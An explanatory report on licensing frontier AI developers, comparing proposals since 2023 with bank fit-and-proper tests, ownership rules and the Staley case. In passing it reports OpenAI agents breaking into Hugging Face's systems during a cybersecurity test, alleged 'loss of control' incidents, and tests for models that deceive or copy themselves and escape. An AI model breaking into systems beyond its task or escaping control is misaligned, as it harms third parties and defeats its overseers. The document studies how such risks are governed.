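# Fit-and-proper tests and corporate governance requirements for licensed AI developers

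## What a licence for AI developers would be, and what it could rest on

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's judgement of whether the people who run, direct and own a firm have the integrity, competence and standing to hold a licence. Bank regulators use such tests to refuse a new bank permission or withdraw it from an existing one. Since 2023 senators, researchers, campaigners and the head of a leading AI company have proposed that firms building the most powerful AI systems should need a licence too. Their proposals cover the systems and the firms' safety procedures at length but barely address the people in charge.

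### Licences and the alternatives to them

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful, and the firm that holds it is the licensee. Most importantly, an applicant may not begin the activity until the regulator agrees, and it has to show that it meets the conditions. Those conditions continue to apply after the licence is granted, so the regulator can suspend or withdraw it if the firm stops meeting them.

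Registration is a lighter duty. A firm gives an authority its name and some facts about its activity, and may then operate without the authority's approval. Disclosure duties require a firm to publish or report information, such as its safety plans or serious accidents, but a firm may still be acting lawfully even if its reports are alarming. Liability applies after someone is harmed and sues, and the firm pays if a court finds it responsible. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to leave to a rule that applies only after they occur. A damages award also does little good if the harm exceeds the firm's assets.

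A registration scheme is in effect a licence, whatever it is called, if officials can refuse to register a firm or can strike it off. A government power to block a dangerous product is not a licence, because the product stays lawful until somebody acts against it. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would create such a power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge to do so, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under a licence, the burden would instead fall on the developer, which would have to satisfy the government first.

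### Developers, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer ("developer" for short) is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They concede that the definition is too loose for a statute, so drafters use things they can measure, such as the amount of computation used in training or the firm's finances. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind Anthropic's bill covers a firm with very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on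 AI research exceeds $1 billion.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for instance, testers build practice targets, give the model an attacker's tools and count how often it breaks in over many runs. They compare the score with a level, ideally fixed beforehand, at which the firm or the regulator would start to worry. Other evaluations measure tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users without being told to. Red-teaming is a looser method in which testers play the adversary and try to provoke dangerous behaviour by any means they can think of.

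A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it evaluates its models for, what thresholds in the results would make it act, and what it would then do. A typical provision might be that if a model can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. Unless the law sets them, the developer chooses the thresholds and responses itself.

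### Three things a licence could rest on

A regulator deciding on a licence could look at how the model behaves in tests, what procedures the firm follows, or who runs and owns the firm. These checks can give very different results for the same firm, as a hypothetical applicant shows.

Suppose a firm called Larkfield wants permission to release a new model. Outside testers have tested the model on several hundred cyberattack and biology tasks, and it scores well below the level that would worry the regulator. If the licence depends on model tests, Larkfield gets it.

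Larkfield's procedures are patchier. It has a safety framework, a risk register and a risk officer who must sign off every training run. But its own logs show that two of the last five runs began without the officer's signature, and the incident register has no entries after March. A regulator who bases licences on procedures would probably reject the application and tell the firm to reapply once it had fixed these problems.

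Larkfield's chief executive used to run a medical-device company, where she withheld reports of faulty units from the regulator. One investor holds enough votes to dismiss the whole board, and has lent the firm money that must be repaid if the release is delayed beyond the spring. A regulator applying a fit-and-proper test would have grounds to refuse a licence outright, however well the model scored.

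The reverse could just as easily happen. A firm with scrupulous managers and a board that can stop a launch would pass a fitness test, but it might train a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital networks. Model tests would then block the release.

The three also differ in when a regulator can examine them. A regulator deciding whether a firm may begin a training run can test only the firm's earlier models, because the new one does not exist yet, but the managers, the owners and most of the procedures are already in place. This favours looking at the firm if the licence is to cover development as well as release. But a regulator cannot learn from a finding about a chief executive's honesty whether the model now on the company's servers could help somebody make a weapon.

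In practice the three would overlap. An official checking whether a firm followed its safety framework will have to read evaluation reports, because the framework ties decisions to them. Hiding a bad test result from the board reflects on a manager's integrity, but the regulator would discover this only if it knew the result. So a regulator may not be able to judge the people at an AI company without considering evaluations.

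### The licensing proposals of 2023 to 2025

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape, and independent audits to check models against the standards. He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that he intended the scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of that day.

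Altman's conditions were about models. Kennedy then asked him in passing about his pay, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. An examiner applying a fitness test would want to know about a chief executive's financial interests, but neither man suggested making the answer a condition of a licence.

The proposal met resistance at once. Hirono told the witnesses that she could not imagine a scheme broad enough to cover the technology, and within days Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* dismissed the plan as not ready. Altman later moved away from it. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 appearance with his May 2025 testimony, in which he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

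Later in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea more fully. They considered licensing alongside two milder options, voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that punishes breaches after they happen. They thought a licence would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They also warned that excessive rules could burden new entrants.

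They also distinguished two points at which a licence might apply. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a medicine, with the developer showing compliance with safety standards before wide release. A development licence would come earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and firms use models internally long before the public sees them. Its conditions might include procedures such as securing models against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing risk before each new training run. In a footnote, they noted that governments could license "either the activity or the entity", but they did not develop the point. When discussing enforcement, they drew a comparison with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. That power can remove someone from the market, but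 it does not require every applicant's managers to pass a test.

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for legislation, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported. The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body would have had the power to audit applicants. The text also calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for "personnel", but this appears to mean the regulator's own staff, because the stated purpose is to prevent regulatory capture and the revolving door between government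 and industry.

Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divided the work into three stages that governments could license separately. In his illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. His conditions were information security, evaluations during and after training, and monitoring once the model was in use. But in January 2024 he described the science of evaluation as "very much in its infancy". His article opened with OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023 and most of the directors then losing their seats. He took this as proof of the limits of self-regulation, yet, a little surprisingly, none of his licence conditions concerns boards.

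*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a tiered licensing scheme. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover sites well before they could train a frontier model quickly. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. The paper specifies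 who should sit on the regulator in some detail, including the balance between the parties and staggered terms of office, but sets no requirement for who may run or own a licensee.

By September 2025 Hawley had moved from proposing licences for firms to proposing tests of their systems. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and would fine firms that did not comply at least $1 million a day.

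None of these proposals made permission depend on the character, competence or independence of managers, directors or owners. The texts do not show whether such a test was thought unworkable or unnecessary, or was not considered because the focus was on the technology.

### The law in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to hold a licence or its managers to pass a fitness test. Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require measures such as independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations, but none of the bills had become law. Federal policy relied largely on voluntary measures, including a process for sharing models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* traces to an executive order of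 June 2026. The state laws in force or on the way in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). We know of no statute in other countries that tests the fitness of AI developers' managers, but one may exist.

The nearest thing to a licence before Congress was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reported that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and could lose it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes model reviews and monitoring for dangerous capabilities but does not specify who may hold an authorisation. Wilkins's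 *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) noted that the penalties include banning individuals from working in the industry for ten years. Such a ban follows a violation, whereas a regulator would apply a fit-and-proper test before granting a licence. The bill was still in committee in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thought that divided government left the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

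There are four positions on whether a licence to develop frontier AI could rest on tests of a firm's managers, board and owners like those that banks face, and whether a regulator could apply these tests without relying on the results of model evaluations. The first is that the government should judge the developer as a firm, because the same people and incentives shape every model it builds, including those it never releases. The second is that the law should require a sound risk-management system and officials should check that the firm follows it, without judging anyone's character. The third is that permission should depend on measuring what a system can do, because that is where the danger lies. The fourth is that officials cannot judge character and governance reliably enough to decide who may develop AI, and that giving them the discretion to try would invite favouritism and abuse.

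## How bank regulators test managers, boards and owners

Bank regulators assess people when a group applies to open a bank, when a bank appoints a director or senior manager, and when an investor buys a large block of its shares. The rules differ between Britain, the euro area and the United States, but regulators in all three can reject a person before anything has gone wrong at the bank.

### Why the tests arose

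Before 1979 Britain had no general licence for taking deposits from the public. The Bank of England informally supervised the established banks, while a fringe of smaller lenders grew largely unsupervised. Many of these lenders got into trouble when the property market fell in 1973 and 1974, and the Bank had to organise a rescue. The Banking Act 1979 then made it unlawful to take deposits without the Bank's permission, which came in two grades. A firm with a high reputation could become a recognised bank. Any other firm needed a licence, and to get one it had to show that each of its directors, controllers and managers was a fit and proper person for the post.

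In 1984 Johnson Matthey Bankers, one of the recognised banks, nearly collapsed under bad loans. The Banking Act 1987 abolished the two grades and applied the fitness test to every authorised institution. The Bank of England had to consider each person's probity, competence, soundness of judgement and diligence. It could also object to a new controller, such as a large shareholder.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated under both Acts. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London, so no single regulator saw the whole group. The Bank of England refused it recognised status in 1980 but granted it a licence, relying partly on the Luxembourg authorities. For years BCCI's managers hid losses with false accounts. In June 1991 its auditors reported fraud on a very large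 scale, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed it. In 1992 Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing earlier warnings vigorously enough.

Britain's fitness test had been law for twelve years when BCCI closed, and BCCI had passed it, although the closure is sometimes given as the origin of such tests. The reforms that followed dealt mostly with the structure of banking groups. For example, a European directive of 1995 required regulators to refuse permission where a firm's links with other companies would prevent proper supervision.

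### The criteria for individuals

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes its criteria in a handbook, which it revised in September 2026. *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists the most important considerations as a person's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The criteria are guidance, and the FCA does not treat them as exhaustive. It assesses a person for a particular job at a particular firm, so someone fit to run a small broker might be unfit to run a large bank.

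The longest part of the test covers honesty, integrity and reputation. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists criminal convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, past investigations, refused or revoked licences, dismissals, and businesses that became insolvent while the person helped to manage them. Officials also ask whether the person has been "candid and truthful" with every regulatory body they have dealt with, in any industry. This requirement of candour means full and timely disclosure to a regulator.

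A conviction does not automatically lead to refusal. *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* shows that the FCA's predecessor, the FSA, had the same policy in 2004. When somebody has broken a financial rule, officials consider how serious and how recent the breach was, whether it was part of a pattern, how senior the person was, and whether they have shown remorse or done anything to put it right.

The other two criteria are simpler. For competence, the FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* covers training, experience and whether the person has enough time for the job. For financial soundness, the main concerns are bankruptcy and unpaid court debts. A person of modest means can pass, and the FCA does not normally ask candidates to list their assets.

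The test also covers private conduct, within limits. The FCA always treats dishonesty outside work as relevant, but lawful opinions on social media do not make a person unfit, even if colleagues find them upsetting. A regulator of AI developers would need a similar limit, because executives publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is and the regulator will have its own view.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and assesses the members of their boards. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates guide to management* lists five criteria:

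- experience;
- reputation;
- conflicts of interest and independence of mind;
- time commitment; and
- the collective suitability of the board.

Collective suitability concerns the board as a group. Five capable lawyers might each pass an individual assessment but make a poor bank board if none of them understands credit risk. Britain similarly requires a firm to ensure that its management body as a whole has the knowledge to understand the firm's activities.

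Independence of mind is a director's ability to form their own view and hold to it under pressure. It differs from formal independence, which means having no family, business or financial ties to the bank or its managers. The *Joint CP on draft guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2020), from the European securities and banking authorities (ESMA and EBA), treats the two separately. A retired professor with no ties to a bank is formally independent but may still agree to whatever the chief executive proposes. A large shareholder is not formally independent but may question proposals more persistently than anyone else on the board.

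The ECB may reassess someone if they change role or new facts emerge, and it can interview candidates. But much of the process is paperwork. According to a 2017 article on Mondaq, a European bank must file a candidate's CV, its own statement of whether the candidate has the required experience, a training plan if they do not, and details of any investigation or sanction involving them.

The ECB's guide to how it applies these criteria is not legally binding, as Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* points out, and national law still governs the decisions. When the ECB revised the guide in 2021, the cooperative banks' association EACB objected, somewhat surprisingly, that the sections on experience, time commitment and reputation were too detailed and might make decisions less predictable.

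### Opening a bank in the United States

A group that wants to open a national bank applies for a charter, or licence, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury. eCFR's *Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association* sets out the federal rules. At least five people must apply as organisers, and they normally all become the bank's first directors, according to the OCC's *Charters* (2021).

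Each organiser, proposed director, executive officer and holder of 10% or more of the voting stock must submit fingerprints and a biographical and financial report. Organisers must have a history of responsibility, personal honesty and integrity. They do not have to be rich, but the OCC expects directors to buy an amount of stock reasonable for their means. It also does not want directors who depend on the bank's dividends or fees to pay their debts.

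The OCC wants a board that can challenge management, with a mix of bank employees and outsiders. It also reviews executives' pay and looks unfavourably on rewards tied only to growth. The application must name the proposed chief executive, and the OCC normally rejects it if that person is unqualified. An objection applies only to that post at that bank, so the same person may be acceptable elsewhere.

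The business plan must cover financial forecasts, the main risks, and the staff and controls that will manage those risks. The OCC evaluates the plan and the organisers together, so unrealistic forecasts count against the people who wrote them. Strength in one area can make up for some weakness in another, but the OCC generally rejects applications with poor plans.

A regulator of AI developers could ask for a similar plan, covering what the firm intends to train, how it will secure the model, and who can stop a training run. Officials could learn something about the founders' competence from the plan, but only if they knew enough about the technology to recognise an unrealistic one.

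The OCC approves a new bank in two steps. Preliminary approval allows the organisers to hire staff and raise capital. They must raise the capital within 12 months and open the bank within 18 months, and the bank may not do any banking until the OCC grants final approval. For at least two years after the bank opens, the OCC keeps the right to object to any new officer or director.

Once that period ends, American rules are lighter than British ones. A healthy national bank can usually replace its chief executive without asking first. Under the rule on changes of directors and senior executives, also in eCFR, a national bank must generally give 90 days' notice of an appointment only if it is short of capital or in "troubled condition". That includes any bank with one of the two worst overall CAMELS ratings, the scores that US examiners give banks.

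### Buying 12% of a bank

A charter review would achieve little if the approved founders could sell the bank to a fraudster soon afterwards, so the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 gives US regulators a say over new owners. The Federal Reserve, which applies the Act to some of the banks it supervises, says one aim is to prevent harm from unsuitable management.

The OCC's *Change in Bank Control* (2023) explains how this works for national banks. Anyone who wants the power to vote 25% or more of a class of a bank's voting shares, or to direct the bank's management or policies, must notify the OCC at least 60 days beforehand. Between 10% and 25%, the OCC presumes that the buyer will have control if the shares are registered under federal securities law, as widely held shares generally are, or if nobody else will hold a larger percentage after the purchase. The FDIC, which insures deposits,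 has a similar 10% rule in its manual *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2024).

Suppose an investor called Adler wants to buy 12% of a national bank's voting shares, which are not registered. If the bank's founder holds 30%, the OCC does not presume that Adler will have control, and she can buy without notifying anyone as long as she has no other means of directing the bank's management. If instead the next largest shareholder holds only 9%, she must either file a notice or persuade the OCC that she will not control the bank. She would face the same choice if the shares were registered, however much the founder held.

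To persuade the OCC, Adler would normally sign commitments to stay off the board, have at most one representative on it, limit her contact with managers to what is customary for a shareholder, and not pledge the shares for a loan. She would also give management the right to vote her shares above the 10% mark, about 20,000, in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote. If 60% of the other votes favoured a merger, management would vote 12,000 of those shares for it and 8,000 against. If she broke any of these commitments, the OCC would treat her as having taken control intentionally.

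If Adler files a notice instead, the OCC investigates her competence, experience, integrity and finances. It can disapprove the purchase if any of these suggests that her control would be against the interests of depositors or the public. Heavy personal debts would be a concern, because she might press the bank to help her repay them. If the OCC refuses, she can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

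The OCC has 60 days to decide once it accepts the notice as complete. It can extend the deadline by 30 days and then, for specified reasons such as missing information, by 45 days up to twice more, for a maximum of 180 days. If the OCC has not acted by the deadline, Adler may go ahead, whereas an applicant for a bank charter must wait for approval.

If Adler's father already owns 14%, the OCC presumes that he and Adler are acting together and counts their shares as one holding of 26%. They must then file a joint notice unless they show that they are acting separately. Without this presumption, relatives could easily evade the percentages by dividing a holding between them. Companies that want to buy control of a bank may instead need the Federal Reserve's approval under a different statute.

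Regulators still depend on buyers to tell them who is behind a purchase. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed a group of Middle Eastern investors to take over the Washington banking company later known as First American, after assurances that BCCI would not control it. Some of the investors were holding their shares for BCCI, but the Federal Reserve did not establish this until about ten years later.

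### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account. Responsibility was spread across committees, and executives could say they had not known about a problem or that it was someone else's responsibility. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms.

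Under the regime, regulators approve senior managers individually. FD Capital's commercial guide *The Fit and Proper Test in Practice* explains that each candidate must satisfy the FCA that they are fit and proper for the specific function. At banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, shares this work with the FCA. Except for short-term cover, a new chief executive cannot start until approved, even if the bank is healthy.

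Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the person will manage. If an operations chief's statement covers the bank's computer systems, for instance, she cannot easily claim after a failure that the systems were somebody else's job. Larger firms must also keep a map of how their managers' responsibilities fit together, so that regulators can look for gaps.

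The statement supports a duty to take reasonable steps. A regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement.

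This part of the regime would be harder to copy for AI than the approval of managers. Banks are subject to many rules, so regulators can usually cite a requirement when something goes wrong. A manager at an AI developer could breach this duty only if the developer had first broken a rule, and legislators would have to write those rules. If the rules required developers to test models before release, a case against the head of testing would depend on how the firm ran its evaluations.

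Below the senior managers, firms do most of the checking themselves. Under *certification*, the firm rather than the regulator certifies that certain staff are fit for their jobs. *Fitness and Propriety* (2019), a guide for firms, provides for a yearly assessment before the certificate is reissued, and extra assessments if a disciplinary case or another concern arises. The FCA expects firms to use substantially the same criteria as it does. A firm must also notify the FCA if it concludes there are grounds to withdraw a senior manager's approval.

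### Jes Staley's letter to the regulator

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2019 the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied that October in a letter Staley had approved, according to *Staley v FCA* from Outer Temple Chambers, whose barrister Henry Reid acted for the FCA.

The case depended on two statements in the letter. The first was that Staley did not have a close relationship with Epstein. The second, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025), was that their last contact had been "well before" he joined Barclays. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) quotes emails in which Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. MPA's *Staley also fined £1.1 million over misleading statements* reports that the two were in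 contact days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015, and had indirect contact in 2016 and 2017.

The FCA decided to fine Staley and ban him from senior roles in financial services. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which reviews such cases independently, and lost on 26 June 2025. According to the headnote of *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the question was whether he had failed to correct inaccurate statements in a letter sent by his employer, Barclays, and the fact that Barclays had sent the letter was not a defence.

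The tribunal found that Staley knew the statements were inaccurate when he approved them and that he had recklessly misled the FCA. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) lists the three rules he broke, which required him to act with integrity, be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose information the FCA would reasonably expect to receive. According to MPA, the tribunal thought he had reason to play down the friendship and had not expected the full extent of his messages to come out. It also doubted his credibility and noted his lack of remorse. The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) reported that the judge called his conduct a "serious failure of judgment" and upheld the ban, but cut the £1.8 million fine by 40%.

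The FCA did not have to show that Barclays had lost money or that a customer had suffered. Staley was unfit because of how he had dealt with the regulator. The same reasoning could apply to the head of an AI developer who approved a misleading letter about an investor, a security breach or a test result. But the FCA could prove its case because it had the emails to compare with the letter. A regulator that saw only what a company chose to send would find such cases very difficult to prove.

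The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, according to Comsure's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*. They did not treat his conduct as a failure of integrity, and he remained chief executive.

### What records can settle and what officials must judge

Anybody could compare Staley's emails with the letter, but the tribunal had to judge whether he had been careless, reckless or dishonest, and it did so partly by considering his motives and credibility. Most of the criteria similarly combine facts that anybody can check with a judgement about the person.

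| Question | What records can settle | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Convictions, court findings, dismissals, earlier bans | Whether past conduct makes the person untrustworthy now |
| Competence | Qualifications, previous posts, other directorships | Whether the experience suits this post at this firm |
| Independence | Shareholdings, loans, family and business ties | Whether the director will stand up to the chief executive |
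| Ownership | Size of the holding, debts, source of the money | Whether the owner is likely to misuse control |
| Candour | What the person told the regulator and what other documents show | Whether a false statement was a mistake, reckless or deliberate |

An AI regulator could borrow most of the checks on records with little change, since a bankruptcy or a shareholding means much the same in any industry. A court could also review a refusal based on them fairly easily. The judgements are harder to transfer. Bank regulators can draw on decades of cases when they decide what experience a chief risk officer needs, but nobody has a comparable record for the person in charge of safety at an AI developer.

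Even a serious conviction may not be enough to show that a person is unfit. The FCA banned a financial adviser named Frensham after he was convicted of a crime unrelated to his clients. JD Supra's *Non-financial misconduct reassessed* reports that the Upper Tribunal found no evidence that he had abused his clients' trust in the four years since, and that the FCA had not shown how the offence was relevant to his work. The tribunal was more receptive to the argument that letting him continue could damage public confidence in the industry. It upheld the ban largely because he had not been open with the regulator. Under its September 2026 guidance, the FCA can find a person unfit for serious private misconduct even if there is little or no risk that they will repeat it at work.

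## The case for judging the developer as a firm

Supporters of this approach want the government to oversee the companies that build frontier models, because many of a company's decisions never show up in a test of a single model. They often cite banking as the precedent. But the main proposals would let officials examine how a developer works without giving them a say over who runs or owns it.

### Why a model makes a poor trigger

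*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the legal case for judging the developer as a firm. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of the firm's own features, such as its research spending. The usual alternatives are rules triggered by a model's features or by what somebody uses it for.

Their main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. These models also do better when they use more computing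 power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Legislators would also have to define training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text from the internet, then refines it with further training that makes up 15% of the total. The total is about 1.06 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold only if the refinement counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other awkward cases, including runs that crash and restart, and models that keep learning after release. States could treat these cases differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

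A law could instead name dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that, because researchers still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill later used the same figure for research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading firms change more slowly than their models. Officials without technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training run.

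A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing $1.8 billion of research among three subsidiaries that each spend only $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the common control tests in banking. They also think evasion would be obvious in an industry with only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

They give more weight to the objection that a spending trigger would miss smaller firms. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company spending $50 million a year might build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

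### Risks outside the model

The trigger decides only which firms the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that officials should then look at the whole firm, because some risks do not come from any model's features. For example, a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safeguard.

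Other risks depend on how a firm combines its models. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks secret biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable in its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. Whether they ever work together depends on the developer's security and its rules for internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies to show when it makes sense to judge the firm. Once pills are on the market, the manufacturer can rarely make them more dangerous. But a bank can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one if its internal processes fail. They think AI developers are more like banks, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release and the developer has to keep responding.

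An incident in 2026 gave this argument some support. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the model as on a company's procedures, controls and norms, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo carries out evaluations inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The incident still suggests that checks just before release come too late for some failures, but it does not show that a government examiner would have noticed the weakness in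 time.

California's attorney general has made a similar claim about the firm in court. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Access to information and the power to act

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes that officials supervise developers, meaning that they can demand internal information from a firm and have discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level, look at a new product before its launch and require changes if something worries them.

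Wills's scheme starts by barring developers from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. This would in effect be a licence, and Wills says supervisors could revoke licences in extreme cases.

Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more detail on anything that concerned them, and sit in on internal meetings. In the early years they might do little more than share good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or require changes to the system.

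Wills gives two main reasons for preferring to judge the developer as a firm rather than set detailed rules. First, many of the worst risks are still speculative, so rules written now could burden developers for no benefit or miss the real danger. Supervisors could instead watch and learn, and intervene if the evidence became worrying. Second, supervisors would see how a developer uses its models internally and would learn of new capabilities before the public did.

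Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to establish, because governments have had little time to try the alternatives.

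### Permanent teams for each firm

The largest banks have their own supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups that worked on no other firm. Each team read its bank's reports, some of which arrived daily, and met regularly with its managers. Over time the team learned how the bank made decisions.

These teams mostly assess how well a bank identifies and manages its risks, and leave the bank to manage them. They look into the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is incomplete. A supervisor of AI developers could work the same way, first finding out who at the firm reads the evaluation results and what happens after a bad one. If a result looked surprising, the supervisor could try to repeat the test itself.

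A permanent team can notice problems sooner than annual inspectors would. Trouble at a bank can develop within weeks, and an AI developer may change its models and security even faster. A permanent team is also harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, because its officials know the firm well and can ask for anything.

Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only where an accident could do great harm and there are few firms to watch. Frontier AI seems to meet the second condition for now. If there are five to ten American developers at the frontier, giving each one a team as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 200 people, not counting specialists shared between teams.

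*From Principles to Rules* (2024), an earlier proposal for close oversight of frontier developers, suggests that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. America's nuclear regulator does this at power plants, where inspectors need to see the equipment. British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices, since they can examine nearly everything remotely. An AI regulator could probably work remotely for most purposes too, but it might want to inspect the models themselves on the developer's premises to avoid keeping copies that somebody could steal.

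### The examination team in ARI's blueprint

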